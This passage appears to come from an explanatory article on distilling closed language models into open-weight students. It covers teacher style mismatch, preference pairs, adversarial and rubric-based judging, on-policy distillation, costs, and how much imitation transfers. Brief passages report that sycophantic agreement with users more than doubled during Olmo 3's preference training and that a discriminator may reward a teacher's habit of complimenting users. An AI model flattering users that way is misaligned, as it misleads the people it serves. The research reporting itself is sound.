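Lambert reports the same problem with later models. Olmo 3's developers built on the OpenThoughts data, and both teams had great difficulty updating their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. The best teacher was often a smaller model that nobody would have picked in advance. Lambert also says researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher's answers made a student worse, and considers this an open research problem.

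One likely cause is a mismatch between the teacher's writing and the student's. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested several teachers on students from the Qwen and Llama families. It notes that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models tend to reason concisely, while DeepSeek-R1 goes into more detail. A strong model may skip a step that a weaker one needs to see. Its wording can also differ so much from the student's that the student spends most of its training learning the wording. The researchers started from models that hadn't yet been trained as assistants, partly so that the style a student had already learned wouldn't clash with the new one.

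### The perplexity premium

In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) measured this mismatch and tried to reduce it. They worked with web agents, models that carry out tasks in a browser, such as buying a list of products and reporting the order codes. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the students were open-weight models small enough to run cheaply.

Their measure starts from surprisal, which is another name for the fine-tuning penalty on a single token. The perplexity premium is the student's average surprisal per token on the teacher's text, minus its average surprisal on its own text in the same situation:

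$$\Pi = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_i -\log \pi\big(y^*_i \mid h, y^*_{<i}\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i -\log \pi\big(y_i \mid h, y_{<i}\big)$$

Here y* is the teacher's text, y is the student's, h is everything the student has seen so far, and π is the student after some initial training on the teacher's demonstrations. If the student gives each of its own tokens a probability of 80% and each of the teacher's 20%, the average surprisal is 0.22 for its own text and 1.61 for the teacher's, so the premium is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal, so the teacher's text has four times the perplexity of the student's.

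Ishmam and Marino found that the teacher's corrections had several times the perplexity of the student's own steps. The gap could reach a factor of ten in the reasoning but was much smaller in the actions, such as clicking a button. The action tokens that fixed a mistake accounted for only a few percent of the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning would therefore mostly teach the student to sound like GPT-5.5.

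Their method, called WebKD, has the teacher correct the student's own failures:

1. The student first trains on the teacher's successful demonstrations, then attempts the training tasks itself.
2. For each failed attempt, the teacher finds the earliest step that put the student on the path to failure.
3. The teacher rewrites that step and every later one, working from the pages the student saw. It also has examples of the student's successful work and imitates their style.
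4. The student trains on the result. Sentences that make the corrected action more probable count for more in the loss, and an extra penalty keeps the student's reasoning close to its old wording while leaving its actions free to change.

In one shopping task, the student needed to return to the shop's home page but was about to click on a search box. An ordinary correction replaced the action and also rewrote the student's plan as a new list of eight steps. The correction in the student's style made the same change to the action but kept the layout of the plan.

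The researchers tested the method on TimeWarp, a benchmark that presents websites in designs from different eras of the internet. This table shows success rates on the design used in training:

| Student | Trained on demonstrations | Best alternative tested | WebKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion weights | 29.8% | 30.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion weights | 25.2% | 26.5% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.4% | 34.3% | 39.8% |

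GPT-5.5 succeeded 70.9% of the time, so the student models were still well behind. They also improved on five designs they hadn't trained on. On live websites, every method succeeded less than 8% of the time.

A separate experiment with the smallest Qwen model isolated the effect of style. The student reached 33.0% when the teacher wrote corrections in its own style, compared with 41.1% when the teacher imitated the student. The difference is about twice its standard error, which is good but not overwhelming evidence. When the student reworded the teacher's corrections, it reached only 25.9%, possibly because the rewording damaged the reasoning.

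A teacher's ability may still matter. With everything else unchanged, corrections from Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller and weaker teacher, brought the student to only 26.9%. Corrections from Claude Opus 5 brought it to 33.3%, also well below the 41.1% reached with GPT-5.5, but a lack of ability seems an unlikely reason. GPT-5.5 may have suited the student better because the student had already trained on its demonstrations. A company choosing a teacher would do better to try several on a small set of prompts than to rely on a leaderboard.

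### What visible reasoning adds

A student model learns more from an answer that includes the reasoning. If the teacher model answers a long tax question with only "£4,310", the student can learn that number but has to infer the method. When the answer shows each deduction, the student can train on the steps, which may also help it with other tax questions.

Ishmam and Marino trained one set of students on only the actions in the teacher's demonstrations and another on the full responses, which also contained reasoning, a plan and notes. Training on the full responses raised the success rate of the smallest Qwen from 9.7% to 29.8%, the larger Qwen from 12.3% to 25.2%, and Gemma from 19.4% to 29.4%. These students were web agents, which rely on their earlier plans and notes to remember what they have done, so visible reasoning probably adds less when a model answers a single question.

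Reasoning can even make up for a weaker teacher. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) found that a 14-billion-weight Qwen student consistently gained more from teachers that reasoned explicitly than from larger teachers that didn't, even when the reasoning teachers were less accurate. This gives open-weight reasoning models an advantage as teachers, since anyone who runs one can read its whole reasoning trace.

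Buyers of a closed model's answers get less of its reasoning. Anthropic, for example, returns at most a summary. A summary may show which approach worked, but it leaves out some of the intermediate steps the student model would otherwise be trained on. Lambert thinks answers to reasoning problems would be very hard to train on without the original reasoning.

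## How can the closed model be used as a judge instead of an author?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a student model on good answers, but it doesn't identify the bad answers the student would otherwise write. RLHF does, because every comparison includes a rejected answer as well as a preferred one. Outsiders can't get the developer's comparisons, but they can use the closed model to make new ones.

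Suppose a student gives a 30% probability to the teacher's answer, 30% to an equally good rewording and 40% to an answer with a wrong date. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answer makes it more likely and both alternatives less likely, even though the rewording is just as good. Training on a comparison between the teacher's answer and the wrong one makes the first more likely and the second less likely, without directly pushing the rewording's probability up or down.

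A developer can get such comparisons by asking the closed model to rank other models' answers, or by assuming that the closed model's answers are better than the student's. The developer can also train a separate model to distinguish the closed model's answers from the student's.

### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to judge models' answers. They gathered 63,967 prompts and had each one answered by four models picked at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Alpaca to GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the scores more consistent, they described what each score meant, showed GPT-4 all four answers at once and asked it to explain its scores.

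A reward model trained only on these scores agreed with people's choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four collections of human comparisons. Adding human data from three of those collections raised the average to 71.0%, but agreement on the fourth stayed almost the same.

A Hugging Face team that included Lambert then used the data to train a chat model, described in *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023). The team first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they then paired the highest-scoring answer with one of the other three, chosen at random, and trained the model on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method.

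DPO uses the formula that reads a reward out of a tuned model. It treats the student in training as the tuned model, so each answer has an implied score of β times the logarithm of how much more likely training has made it. Putting the scores of the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

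Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the reference model is the student before DPO. Both scores start at zero, so the predicted chance of the recorded choice is 50% and the penalty is 0.69. With the β of 0.1 that Zephyr used, if training makes the preferred answer 150 times as likely as before and the rejected one 1/150 as likely, their scores become 0.5 and −0.5. The predicted chance then rises to 73% and the penalty falls to 0.31.

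Tunstall and colleagues also tested whether the rejected answers mattered. After the first fine-tuning, the student scored 6.64 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks. Further fine-tuning on only the top-ranked UltraFeedback answers lowered this to 6.19, while DPO on pairs of top-ranked and rejected answers raised it to 7.00. DPO failed without the first fine-tuning. The student scored 4.76 because it hadn't learned the format of a conversation.

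The final Zephyr scored 7.34, ahead of the 6.86 scored by Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times larger, but well behind GPT-4's 8.99. It remained much weaker than closed models at mathematics and programming. GPT-4 graded the test and had also supplied the rankings used to train Zephyr. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and models distilled from it, so the test partly measured how well Zephyr had learned GPT-4's preferences.

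### Preference pairs in Olmo 3

A more recent experiment supports Zephyr's result with a test that depends less on a judge's taste. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute prepared pairs of answers to train a 7-billion-weight reasoning model. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model wrote the preferred answers, and a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model wrote the rejected ones. Fine-tuning the student on the preferred answers lowered its average across ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The researchers suspect that the student had little to gain from imitating the preferred answers because it had already trained on better ones, but it could still learn from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers.

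The developers assumed that the larger model's answer in each of these pairs was better, so nobody had to judge them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared labels based on this assumption with labels from GPT-4o, using answers from Qwen models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion weights. Students trained on either set of labels performed about equally well, except on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test. For many skills, a developer may therefore not need a closed model as a judge.

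The Allen Institute still used a closed model as a judge for part of its data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preference data for a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 included 125,000 pairs labelled by model size and 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, with answers from 23 open models. Olmo's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during preference training. Training on only the size-labelled pairs led to more sycophancy than training on only the GPT-judged pairs, so cheap labels may have a drawback that tests of ability don't measure.

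### SODA

All these pairs compare answers from other models, so they may miss the student's own mistakes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, always use the student's answer as the rejected one. They assume that a small student's answer is nearly always worse than a leading model's. Their procedure is simple:

1. Before any training, the student writes one answer to each of about 192,000 prompts. This takes less than 30 minutes on four processors.
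2. The student is warmed up by fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's answers to the same prompts.
3. DPO trains the student to prefer GPT-5-Chat's answer to its own original answer.

The developer never sends the student's answers to the teacher, so it pays only for the teacher's text. Chen and colleagues call the method "semi on-policy" because the rejected answers come from the student but stay fixed as the student changes.

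GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt, then graded that answer and the student's, each out of ten. The score is the student's percentage of the combined marks, so 50 means the student did as well as GPT-4o.

A 3-billion-weight Qwen student scored highest, at 49.2, when the rejected answers were its own. It scored 48.0 when they came from a Llama model and 47.7 when they were deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o mini. A Llama student showed the same pattern, probably because training a student against mistakes it would never make does little to correct its actual mistakes.

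Replacing the rejected answers with new ones partway through DPO surprisingly lowered the Qwen student's score, to 48.5 or 47.8 depending on the timing. By then the student had improved, so its answers were less reliably worse than the teacher's, and some labels were probably wrong.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

A developer can also replace the fixed labels with a model that learns to recognise the teacher's answers. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call their version Generative Adversarial Distillation, or GAD. It adapts an older technique for generating images, in which one network makes pictures and another learns to tell them from real photographs. In GAD, the student writes answers and a second model, the discriminator, scores them. The objective is

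$$\max_G\min_D V(G,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_t)}\big[-\log\sigma\big(D(y_t)-D(G(x))\big)\big]$$

Here y_t is the teacher's answer to prompt x, G(x) is the student's answer, and D is the discriminator's score. The expression in brackets is the Bradley–Terry penalty used to train an ordinary reward model, with the teacher's answer always labelled as preferred. Training the discriminator lowers the penalty by raising the teacher's score relative to the student's, while training the student raises the penalty by improving the score of the student's answers. The penalty reaches 0.69 when the two answers score the same.

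The training runs as follows:

1. **Collection.** The researchers took 200,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and stored GPT-5-Chat's answer to each.
2. **Warm-up.** In one pass through the data, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an output that gives a single score, and learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's.
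3. **Student update.** The student writes eight answers to each prompt. The discriminator scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.
4. **Discriminator update.** The discriminator trains on the same eight answers, each paired with the teacher's stored answer.
5. **Repetition.** The two updates alternate for two more passes through the data.

The developer can complete the training with the stored answers, without querying the teacher again. Warming up the discriminator matters because one that is much too strong or too weak gives the student little useful feedback. A 7-billion-weight student scored 50.8 with the full method, 49.0 when the discriminator had no warm-up, and 49.2 with plain fine-tuning.

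Ye and colleagues also used the GPT-4o score, so this table shows their results alongside SODA's, on prompts of the same kind as the training data. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7.

| Student | Before distillation | Plain fine-tuning | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | Not reported |
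| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

The 14-billion-weight student ended slightly above its teacher, but it had started only 1.7 points below. If GPT-4o gave its own answers 8 out of 10, the student's marks would have risen from 8.0 to about 8.2 with plain fine-tuning and 8.7 with GAD, compared with 8.6 for the teacher. GPT-5-Chat is clearly a stronger model than a 14-billion-weight Qwen, so a test that barely separates them before training can't show that GAD closed the gap.

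Some of the gain may come from longer answers. The GAD student's answers averaged 439 tokens, a third longer than the teacher's, while plain fine-tuning produced answers close to the teacher's length. But human judges also chose GAD's answers more than half the time in almost every comparison. Plain fine-tuning copied more of the teacher's exact phrases but scored lower, which suggests GAD taught the student something beyond wording.

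GAD's advantage was less consistent with other judges. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment at Meta with two students and three open-weight judges. Averaged over four sets of prompts, GAD's lead over plain fine-tuning ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points.

SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average, and trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen in about 4 hours instead of 40. The time saving is more convincing than the higher score, because Chen and colleagues took GAD's scores from the original paper, in which students picked their words with some randomness. SODA's students always chose the most likely word, and that difference could account for some of the lead.

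SODA also depends on a clear gap between teacher and student. Chen and colleagues expect trouble with students of about 72 billion weights or more, but the table suggests it could start at a much smaller size. The 14-billion-weight Qwen was so close to GPT-5-Chat before training that many of its rejected answers might have been as good as the preferred ones.

### Why the discriminator has to keep learning

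In another experiment, Ye and colleagues warmed up the student, trained a discriminator on its answers, and then froze the discriminator and used it as an ordinary reward model. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, roughly four times the teacher's average. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

A result from Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues helps to explain the difference. Suppose the discriminator sees answers A and B and knows that one came from the teacher and the other from the student. If the teacher writes each answer with probability τ and the student with probability q, the odds that A is the teacher's are τ(A)q(B) to τ(B)q(A). In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of these odds, so the ideal discriminator's score is

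$$D^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. Say the teacher writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student does the reverse. The gap in A's favour is then log 16, or 2.77. Once the student also writes A 80% of the time, an up-to-date discriminator scores A and B equally and the pressure stops. A frozen one would still favour A by 2.77, so the student would keep going until it almost never wrote B. It would also have to score answers unlike any it had trained on, such as very long ones.

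The formula also shows that GAD doesn't recover what the teacher's developer rewarded. The discriminator learns how the two models differ, so it rewards whatever the teacher writes more often than the student does, whether that is a correct proof or a habit of complimenting the user.

A continually updated discriminator can lose the ability to detect mistakes that the student has temporarily stopped making. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues therefore drew half of the discriminator's training data from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons. This raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over ordinary GAD.

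Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, point out another weakness. The discriminator learns to separate the teacher's answers from the student's, but the student learns from differences among its own eight answers. The reinforcement learning algorithm takes each score's distance from the group's average and divides it by the group's spread. If seven answers score 1.00 and one scores 1.01, the algorithm rewards that one as strongly as if it had scored 2.00, even though the tiny difference may be noise. In one GAD run, about 15% of groups had a spread less than a quarter of the overall spread. An extra penalty for bunched scores cut this to under 2%.

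### Rubrics written by the teacher

A discriminator's score doesn't explain why one answer is preferred to another. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, had the teacher state its reasons as a rubric. For each prompt, the teacher wrote four answers and read eight from the student. It then listed 4 to 12 criteria on which its own answers were good and the student's were weak, each weighted from 1 to 5. In a separate step, the teacher marked each student answer as passing or failing each criterion, without seeing its own answers or being told which model wrote the answer. The reward was the weighted share of criteria passed.

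One problem was to find when n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. The first three terms add up to n(n + 1)(n + 2), which is always even, so the whole expression is odd and never divisible by 2024. One student answer factorised the expression correctly but missed the general argument, while another invented a derivation and guessed 337. Their overall grades were close, at 0.70 and 0.55, but their rubric scores were 0.77 and 0.23.

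With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, a 4-billion-weight Qwen student raised its success rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 24% to 65%. GAD reached only 28%, perhaps because the student was so far behind that the discriminator could always distinguish its answers from the teacher's. When GPT-5.2 gave an overall grade instead of using the rubric, the student reached 62.5%, so most of the gain came from having a capable judge, and the rubric added a little.

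These results are for the student with its reasoning mode switched off. With it on, the student solved 70% of the problems before training, and the rubric method raised that to 75%. Much of the larger gain with reasoning mode off may therefore have come from getting the student to write out reasoning it could already do.

To find out what the method transfers, Hong and colleagues ran a second comparison with an open-weight teacher, a 30-billion-weight Qwen model whose probabilities they could see. They took 3,120 answers to competition problems and measured how often each kind of reward ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, where chance would be 50%. Rubric scores ranked the correct answer higher 90% of the time, but the probability the teacher gave to each answer did so only 35% of the time. The teacher assigned higher probability to fluent but mistaken reasoning than to correct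 reasoning in an unfamiliar style.

During rubric training, the student's word choices became more like the teacher's and then less like them, while its accuracy kept rising. Hong and colleagues think the student first picked up the teacher's conventions and then learned to solve problems in its own way. If so, the method transfers some of the teacher's standards for a good solution as well as its style.

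The evidence comes mainly from mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong and the rubrics emphasized features associated with correct answers. Gains were much smaller elsewhere. Scores rose from 83.3 to 84.9 on a test of health advice and barely rose on following instructions. It is uncertain whether a rubric can capture a closed model's tact or caution as well as it captures a valid proof. The teacher also derives the criteria from only a few answers, so they may not match the ones its developer used.

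### On-policy distillation with visible probabilities

A developer that runs an open-weight teacher can get feedback on every token. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, define on-policy distillation as training with a teacher's guidance on text the student has generated. In the usual version, the student writes an answer and the teacher reads it, calculating how likely it would have been to write each token itself. The feedback on a token is

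$$A_t=\log\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{student}}(y_t)$$

If the student gave a word a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 5%, the feedback is −2.08 and the word becomes less likely. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the feedback is +1.10. A 1,000-token answer yields 1,000 of these numbers, whereas a discriminator or a rubric gives one reward for the whole answer. On average, this training lowers the divergence D_KL(π_student‖π_teacher), which favours a student that does a few things the teacher does well over one that covers everything the teacher might write.

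*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used this method to combine specialist teachers in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. On a scale where 0 is the original student's level and 1 is the specialists', the combined student scored 0.94, compared with 0.88 for reinforcement learning on all three subjects together and 0.82 for fine-tuning on the specialists' answers. At a larger scale, Xiaomi's 309-billion-weight MiMo-V2-Flash, trained with the same method, matched or beat its specialist teachers on five of seven benchmarks. Having the teachers read the student's answers took almost no extra time, because they could read finished answers while the student wrote others.

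Others have adopted the approach. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialist models into one with 250 billion weights, using the teachers' probabilities for the entire vocabulary. But the probabilities may not be essential. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned training on fixed teacher answers did just as well, and averaging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains.

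Hong and colleagues' results also seem to conflict with those of Ma, Wei and colleagues. With the open-weight Qwen teacher, students trained with rubrics averaged 46% on four mathematics tests, while those trained with token probabilities averaged only 33%. One likely explanation is that the teachers and student in *MOPD* were more closely related. The specialists had started from the same fine-tuned model as the student, so their probabilities differed from the student's mainly where specialist training had changed them. Hong and colleagues' teacher was a separate, larger model, so its probabilities reflected differences in style as well as ability. Ma, Wei and colleagues found that a shared origin was critical for stable training. A closed model and an outsider's student almost never have one, so token probabilities might help an outsider less than the *MOPD* results suggest, even if the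 service provided them.

### The cost of a closed judge

The analyst Ben Thompson has written that distillation now takes place during reinforcement learning. Lambert argues in response that Chinese developers can't be making much use of the strongest closed models as judges, because judging every answer would cost too much and models grade unreliably. Anthropic has reported that rivals used Claude in something like this role, but Lambert thinks there were too few samples to have had much effect.

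The cost of judging depends heavily on scale. A run the size of GAD's produces 3.2 million student answers. If Claude Fable 5.2 read 1,000 tokens and wrote 100 for each verdict, judging them all would cost about $38,000 at list price. A further 1,000 tokens of reasoning per verdict would add $128,000. Agents are more expensive to judge because their records are longer. Reading a million attempts of 100,000 tokens each would cost $800,000, excluding the judge's output. Large developers could afford some of these sums, but they repeat training runs many times, which multiplies the cost.

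Small runs are much cheaper. Hong and colleagues estimate that their whole rubric experiment, with about 17,000 prompts and eight student answers to each, cost about $1,500 in fees. Their results also weaken the claim that such judges are too noisy, at least in mathematics, since even GPT-5.2's overall grades produced a large improvement. But developers need a judge least in mathematics, because a program can check the final answer for almost nothing. There is less evidence that a judge's grades stay reliable over a long run on open-ended writing, which a program can't check. Lambert's argument is therefore persuasive for large-scale training, especially of agents, but not as a general rule against closed judges.

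A developer can avoid most of the expense by buying verdicts once, as UltraFeedback did, and training its own reward model on them. The cost then no longer grows with the length of the reinforcement learning. But a fixed reward model can fail as GAD's frozen discriminator did, so the developer may have to buy new verdicts as the student's answers change.

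## What does the copy learn, and what does it miss?

In early 2023, many people in the technology industry expected cheap copies to wipe out the lead of companies such as OpenAI. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by making their own copies and comparing people's ratings of the answers with how many answers were correct.

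### The False Promise experiments

The researchers started from three base models, which had only learned to predict text. These were OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. For broad imitation, they collected ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, mostly on ShareGPT, and trained students on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this text.

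About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

The copies did much worse on Natural Questions, a test of facts that appear in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31 on it. This table shows the scores of the two LLaMA students:

| Training on ChatGPT's answers | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
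|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted imitation | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation also brought no improvement on exam questions or programming problems, however much data the researchers added. Larger base models did steadily better.

For targeted imitation, ChatGPT wrote 6,000 short questions and answers modelled on ten from the benchmark. Training the larger student on them closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. But 6,000 questions can cover only a small part of Wikipedia, so the student probably gained little of ChatGPT's knowledge and learned mostly to give a brief answer from what it already knew.

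For the same reason, the fall from 20 to 15 is poor evidence that broad imitation destroyed knowledge. The benchmark gives credit only for an exact match, which penalises the chatty answers that ShareGPT teaches. Gudibande and colleagues themselves suspect that conversational training data conflicts with the benchmarks. The scores do clearly show that broad imitation didn't add any knowledge.

What the copies did pick up was style. The researchers measured how closely each answer resembled ChatGPT's, and used a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt as a rough ceiling:

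| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
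| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

One example shows how this could mislead a rater. The researchers asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm, actor–critic, improves on another called REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the copy each wrote an introduction, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and the copy's was completely wrong, but only someone who knew the subject could have seen that difference in accuracy.

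Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model gets its knowledge from text prediction, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning only teaches it how to bring that knowledge out. They advise open-source developers to build better base models instead of imitating closed models. Their conclusion also implies that a company whose only advantage is its secret fine-tuning data is easier to imitate than one with a better base model, because a competitor with an equally good base model can easily copy its assistant's manner.

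They also name several weaknesses in their study. ChatGPT may have seen the benchmark questions in training, which would exaggerate its lead. They used the teacher only to write answers, never to judge them, and unlike Lion's developers, they didn't look for the student's weak spots. Another limitation is that the students had at most 13 billion weights and used base models that are now very old.

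### Prompting a base model to imitate an assistant

If fine-tuning mostly brings out what a base model can already write, a good prompt might have much the same effect. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, using the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and its post-trained version, Llama 2 Chat. On 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated the base model's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. A prompt with three worked examples raised this to 4.3, and Chat scored 4.9.

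They then tried to get the base model to write what Chat would have written, and measured similarity by the share of distinct word stems that two answers had in common. Two of Chat's answers to the same question shared 34% on average. With the best prompt, the closest of five answers from the base model shared 33% with Chat's.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. The best prompt included GPT-4's summary of the answer the base model was supposed to match, so the prompt supplied much of the content. The comparison also used the base model's best attempt out of five but Chat's average. And most of the questions were requests for advice or opinion with no single right answer, such as who the greatest woman in history is. The experiment is decent evidence that the base model could already produce the tone and layout. It doesn't show whether post-training adds ability, because it didn't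 include any hard problems.

### Distilled reasoning models

DeepSeek published much better evidence on ability in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples generated by R1, without applying any reinforcement learning to the six models. The table gives percentages for competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

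| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1 student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1 student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Same 32-billion base, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Style alone can't explain these scores, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a confident tone earns no marks. The 32-billion-weight student came within about 7 points of its teacher in mathematics and 9 in the other two subjects. It also clearly beat the model that DeepSeek trained from the same base with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Such copies can be uneven. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o in mathematics but only half as high in programming.

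DeepSeek could train on R1's full reasoning traces, so these results may overstate what someone copying a closed model could achieve.

Very small datasets can also work if the student is strong. *s1* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on only 1,000 examples from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The student scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. Adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop could also make it reason for longer.

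A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so the student must have known most of it already. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) supports this by showing that smaller students score lower on AIME after training on the same thousand examples. Qwen models scored 37% with 32 billion weights, 23% with 14 billion and 7% with 1.5 billion. In the same tests, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight student scored 40%. It started from a different version of Qwen, but a gap this large suggests that training on hundreds of times more data taught it something the thousand examples couldn't.

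Small differences in score between these models are weak evidence that one is better than another. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and in *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), the score of DeepSeek's smallest student ranged from 18% to 37% depending on the random seed.

### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

A student model that has practised mathematics could improve at mathematics and nothing else. Several studies had concluded that supervised fine-tuning leads models to memorise, while reinforcement learning helps them generalise. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that whether supervised fine-tuning generalises depends on the data, the student model and the length of training.

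They trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems, with reasoning traces and answers from the 32-billion-weight Qwen3. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same solutions without the reasoning traces, or on traces from Countdown, a simple arithmetic game. These are the results for the 14-billion-weight Qwen3:

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
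|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics without reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Countdown with reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Countdown contains no chemistry or physics, yet training on it raised the science score by 9 points. The student must have learned a way of working, such as checking a step or abandoning a bad approach, that helped it use what it already knew. This makes the distinction Gudibande and colleagues drew between style and ability less clear, because pausing to check is a habit of writing that a student can pick up by imitation and that also leads to more right answers.

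Their advice about base models still stands. Trained on the same mathematics data, the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 reached only 47.7% on AIME 2024, and the older InternLM2.5 reached 16.7% despite its 20 billion weights. Qwen models with fewer than 8 billion weights gained little or got worse. They wrote at great length, as the teacher did, but didn't match its results.

Training time also mattered. In programming and science, scores often fell at first and then rose above their starting point. After one pass through the data, Ren and colleagues saw the same weak results outside mathematics as earlier researchers, but the weakness mostly disappeared after eight passes. The students in the False Promise experiments also made only one pass. But they were learning from ordinary chat rather than long reasoning, so it is hard to know whether more training would have helped them.

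Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning more directly by training the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 both ways on the same mathematics problems. The student trained to imitate one correct answer per problem from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but did worse on other kinds of reasoning. It scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, where random guessing among the usual ten options would give about 10%. A score that low suggests that the student often failed to answer in the required form, so it probably hadn't lost all the knowledge being tested.

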